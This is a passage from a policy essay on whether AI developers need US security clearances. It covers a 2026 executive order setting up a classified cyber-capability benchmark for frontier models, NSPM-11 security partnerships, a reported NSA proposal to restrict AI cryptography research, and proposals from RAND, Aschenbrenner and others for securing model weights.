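Even a complaint that goes smoothly might not change what a lab does. These laws protect the employee from punishment, but they don't let an inspector general force a company to withdraw a model. An intelligence committee can question officials in private and threaten their budgets, which could be enough to stop a dangerous military use, but it would have much less influence over a commercial training run. Coxon put pressure on the whole industry because millions of people could read what he wrote, but a cleared employee with better evidence might have to make the case to a few dozen people.

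## Clearances without a defense contract: the federal orders of June 2026

An AI developer may now need cleared staff even if it sells nothing to the military. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a classified test of how well AI models can hack. Three days later he signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that offers AI developers help protecting their technology from foreign states. Neither document requires a facility clearance, but a lab needs someone with a personnel clearance to see the classified parts of the test or of the help offered.

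### The classified benchmark

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. The three were the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

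Only a model's hacking ability determines whether it qualifies, so a model that could help a novice make a nerve agent but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The aim is to let companies that run critical infrastructure strengthen their defenses early. The order requires confidentiality, intellectual property, cybersecurity and insider risk protections for the developer during the review.

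The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. Suppose a lab plans to give a new model to banks and power companies on March 31 and to everyone else in May. The government's access could begin on March 1, and the lab wouldn't have to delay the public release.

Under section 3(c), this part of the order does not authorize a mandatory license or "preclearance" for new models. (Preclearance here means approval of a product, not a security clearance.) A lab can therefore decline the review and release its model anyway. However, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out that the government has plenty of other leverage, including procurement, research funding and export controls. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used an export control to cut off foreign nationals'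 access to two Anthropic models.

### The framework of August 2026

The 60 days ended on August 1. The White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

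Officials met representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss the framework, but announced no agreement. Campus Technology cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. The three companies wanted to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House accepted this. These leading labs therefore had a chance to shape the rules, which smaller developers can't read.

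The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The reason for the exclusion isn't obvious, since a confidential 30-day head start before the weights are released could still help defenders. The exclusion will matter more as open models get better at hacking.

It also isn't clear whether the reviews have started. On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He didn't name the companies involved or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model.

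Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, asked the administration for a public framework in an August 3 letter. They wanted to know how officials would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. By early September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy had also criticized the secrecy, and federal agencies had been sued over it, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

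### Who can learn why a model qualified

The order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the government. Because the benchmark is classified, only employees with the right clearance and a need to know can see its contents. If the designation itself isn't classified, the government could tell an uncleared chief executive that a model had qualified, but not which tests it had passed.

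That would make the result hard to use. Suppose the NSA finds that a model is unusually good at breaking into water plants' control systems. A cleared security manager at the lab could learn this, but might not be able to tell the uncleared researchers who could train the ability out of the model or build a filter for it. The manager also couldn't ask them whether the NSA had made a mistake, such as scoring a lucky guess as a skill.

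The method of testing also affects who needs a clearance. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service or running a copy inside a government system. If the NSA typed classified test questions into the company's ordinary service, the questions would reach servers that uncleared staff maintain. The agency would probably want a copy on its own systems or a separate service with cleared engineers. Anthropic's nuclear-related tests with the Energy Department took place in a Top Secret environment for the same reason.

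A lab can't wait until a review begins to seek clearances. At 2026 processing times, an employee who entered the clearance process on the first day of a 30-day review would, on average, get a final Top Secret decision about seven months after the review ended, though temporary eligibility might come sooner. A lab that expects to release several covered models therefore has an incentive to keep a few cleared people on staff permanently, which gives it a new reason to want a facility clearance.

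The review may not be enough for a lab to get a facility clearance. The NSA could perhaps sponsor a lab based on a testing agreement, and a limited clearance might be enough. The agency could instead clear one or two individuals outside the program, which would spare the company the inspections and the foreign ownership review.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has the final say over both the standard and whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the process can catch an error. The article proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, to assess the standards. These centers already have cleared staff and secure facilities, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the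 final decision. The article also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none.

The research centers would be a real improvement, although their main customer is the government and the public still couldn't see their work. Publishing the criteria for partners would be easier. A rule about which banks or utilities may use a model early doesn't reveal how to hack anything, so there is little reason to classify it.

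### What section 4(c) of NSPM-11 offers

Section 4(c) directs the Defense Secretary, the Energy Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced American AI from theft, including by distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. According to the text of the memorandum from the White House, they may include:

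- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which government and company staff attack a model to find its weaknesses
- help with vetting employees
- security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and digital protection for data centers
- technical support like that given to "Defense Industrial Base partners", the companies that supply the military

The word "may" means agencies don't have to offer any particular item, and "willing" means a lab can refuse. A lab doesn't need a defense contract to take part. Even a company at odds with the Pentagon over contract terms could in principle accept, since section 4(c) doesn't exclude such companies. However, the same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

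"Assisting with personnel vetting" could mean several things. The government could sponsor some of the lab's employees for clearances. It could check names against its own records and send the lab a recommendation, as Just Security has suggested, without clearing anyone. Or it could advise the lab on what to ask applicants. Only sponsorship would make Part 117 apply, and the memorandum doesn't specify which Trump meant.

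The comparison with defense contractors doesn't settle the question either. Most of those companies have no facility clearance, and the NSA offers many of them free cybersecurity services that don't require one, such as blocking connections to known malicious websites. A lab could receive the same support without anyone there holding a clearance. But officials often can't share intelligence about a specific foreign operation in useful detail with people who have no clearance.

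Section 5(b) may bring individual researchers into the clearance system. It calls for an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts who would help federal agencies when needed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes them as "top non-governmental experts", which would presumably include people at frontier labs. Members who worked on classified problems would need clearances, but their employers might not.

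### What has happened since the October deadline

The agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to develop the partnerships. No agency appears to have announced a partnership under section 4(c), and it isn't public whether the government has vetted any lab employee under the memorandum.

The government appears to be doing related work. The memorandum assigned the NSA's part to its AI Security Center, which the NSA now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center. The center's web page invites industry, universities and national laboratories to become partners. On September 8, before the deadline, the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA published an advisory that labs could read without a clearance. It covers distillation of US models by companies based in China.

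The clearest sign came on December 8, when the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were targeting AI labs' "models, research, and people" and that it was working with the labs to defend them, as Lotz (2026) reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The published parts of the statement don't mention NSPM-11, vetting or clearances. The work with the labs could be part of section 4(c) partnerships, or informal cooperation that would have happened anyway.

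OpenAI and Anthropic have also hired people from US intelligence to strengthen their own defenses, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Former intelligence officers may know how to vet staff, but their old clearances don't give them access to classified information at a lab that has no classified work.

### The dispute over cryptography research

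The NSA issued its December 8 statement during an argument about a much more demanding kind of clearance. Two days earlier, Reuters had reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the agency was considering requiring government clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Reuters said the agency was also considering limits on commercial users' ability to search for flaws in cryptographic algorithms with AI, and a right to see significant code-breaking results first. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the Reuters report.

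According to those sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google had largely stopped in November. The NSA had shared its proposals with the companies, but Reuters couldn't establish whether they would become formal rules, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). In that statement, the agency didn't directly deny that it was considering a clearance rule.

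The reported proposal would turn a clearance, which under Part 117 lets someone receive the government's secrets, into a license to do research with a company's own money and computers. Part 117 offers no obvious legal basis for that, because a lab's original mathematics isn't classified unless the government owns or controls it. Section 3(c) of the executive order wouldn't necessarily prevent such a rule, since it concerns licenses for AI models and limits only what the order itself authorizes. The labs could agree to the rule voluntarily, as they reportedly agreed to the pauses.

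The NSA has good reason to worry that if an AI system finds a way to break encryption that banks and governments use, publishing the method before they have replaced that encryption could do enormous damage. But a clearance rule would bind only labs that accept it or that US law can reach. Foreign researchers could look for the same flaws, and noncitizens at American labs would have to leave the work. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts argue that controls on the research would hurt national security. A duty to warn the government before publishing would address the immediate danger with less damage, since it wouldn't restrict who may do the research.

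### Could the infrastructure route fit?

Part 117 already has a way to clear companies that have no classified contract. Section 117.22 covers the Department of Homeland Security's Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program, which grew out of a 2015 executive order by President Obama. The department uses the program to share classified cybersecurity information with employees of private companies that own or operate critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. Each company appoints a security point of contact, who must be eligible for access to classified information and who keeps the department informed about the company and its cleared employees.

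A power company, for example, might need to know that a foreign intelligence service has found a way into a particular type of control equipment. The company doesn't sell anything to Homeland Security, so it has no contract to justify a clearance, but under the program, the need to protect the power grid is sufficient justification.

AI labs would fit this route in some respects. The information they most need from the government is about cyberattacks, as is the benchmark in Executive Order 14409. CISA, which helped design the voluntary framework, is part of the same department. Federal policy also lists information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, so the government might be able to include labs without creating a sector for AI.

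The definition of critical infrastructure is a poorer fit. It covers systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would seriously harm the country, such as a model that hospitals and banks rely on every hour. The theft of model weights doesn't fit that definition very well, because the lab keeps its own copy and its service continues.

The program is also limited in scope. It could let a handful of people at a lab hear about threats and perhaps benchmark results. It wasn't designed to vet the hundreds of employees who might be able to copy a model, or to set rules for the unclassified computers where the model runs. It also wouldn't help with nuclear testing, which requires the Energy Department's approval for access to Restricted Data. Still, it looks like a better starting point than an ordinary facility clearance for a lab that wants threat briefings but no government contract.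 It isn't publicly known whether any lab has used it.

### Proposals to go further

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for government-grade security in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to match human researchers within a few years and argued that it would then decide the balance of military power. He said China could erase the American lead by stealing model weights or the research ideas that make training more efficient. He thought the labs protected both about as well as an ordinary technology startup would, and that no private company could hold off a determined state alone.

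He therefore wanted data centers cut off from outside networks, research done in secure rooms like those used for intelligence work, and researchers strictly vetted and given security clearances. He thought government help was essential and expected the government to eventually take a leading role in developing the technology. His plan would in practice require companies to have facility clearances, because employees ordinarily can't hold personnel clearances through a company that lacks a facility clearance.

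RAND set out a more gradual approach the same year in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a lab should be able to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal groups and many insiders. Level 5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which RAND imagines as up to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND concluded that no lab could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably need help from the national security community.

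A lab's level depends on which attacks it can withstand, whatever its legal status. A lab could have a Top Secret facility clearance and still be at level 2 if it guarded its weights badly. It could also reach a high level with private vetting and no clearance.

The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into a standard that labs can build to. Its work covers personnel as well as computers, networks, buildings and suppliers. A private standard can't usefully require a facility clearance, because a lab needs a government sponsor to get one. Labs that adopt the standard will have to vet their own staff, unless the government agrees to help under section 4(c).

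In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) from the AI policy publication Transformer. Information would flow mainly from the company to the government, so the company wouldn't need a clearance to let the evaluators in. If the evaluators used classified tests, they might need clearances themselves, and only the company's cleared staff could discuss the results in full, as under Executive Order 14409.

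| Proposal | Facility clearance | Vetting of lab staff |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Needed in practice | Government clearances and strict monitoring |
| RAND's security levels | Not required | Private, and stricter at higher levels |
| SL5 Task Force standard | Not required | Private, possibly with government help |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Not needed to admit evaluators | Not needed to admit evaluators |

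### Would clearances stop foreign theft?

The NSA says foreign services target labs' models, research and people. Clearances directly address only the people. They do nothing to stop distillation, in which a company uses a model's answers to copy it, because the company can get those answers through customer accounts without placing a spy on the lab's staff. The September advisory described such campaigns as "industrial-scale".

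Facility security clearances also protect less against hacking than their name suggests, because a lab's model weights usually fall outside Part 117's computer security rules. DCSA could give a lab's classified room the highest rating while the weights were stored on a poorly defended commercial server. To require weight security, the government would have to write it into a contract or a new law, either of which could apply to a lab without a clearance.

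The argument for requiring clearances is much stronger for insider threats. In March 2024 the Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. A clearance holder would have had to report the foreign travel and business ties, and investigators might have noticed the pattern. But Ding was a Chinese citizen, so a rule requiring clearances would have barred him and every honest colleague of the same nationality from the job. Clearances also aren't reliable protection, since Edward Snowden had one.

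The wait for clearances is a problem mainly for individual labs. If 5,000 AI researchers applied at once, they would add only about 3 percent to the 152,000 investigations that DCSA had pending in the spring quarter of 2026. But each researcher would still face the usual wait, during which a lab may release several models. A lab could reduce the delay by letting staff work while the government vetted them, but that would leave the most sensitive period unprotected.

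The loss of talent is harder to avoid, because money and planning can't fix it. Aschenbrenner's version would remove all noncitizens from core research unless Congress or the President changed the rules. Some would legally take their knowledge to laboratories abroad, which could give a rival much of what the policy was meant to protect. The risk-based vetting that Just Security proposes seems better for people who work only with the lab's own technology.

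The voluntary system has already weakened public oversight, because outsiders can't read the framework, see the benchmark or find out which models have qualified. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex. Clearing all of a lab's researchers would weaken oversight further, because the people best able to judge the government's tests would have signed a lifelong promise not to reveal classified details. But if no one at the labs had a clearance, no one outside the government could check its results.

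A lab can reduce this conflict by clearing only a small group that includes safety researchers. The NSA could also help by releasing a general description of its threshold and the number of models that have reached it. Uncleared researchers could then at least ask whether the threshold makes sense. For now, even a lab that has volunteered for a review may have to accept the result without being able to check it.
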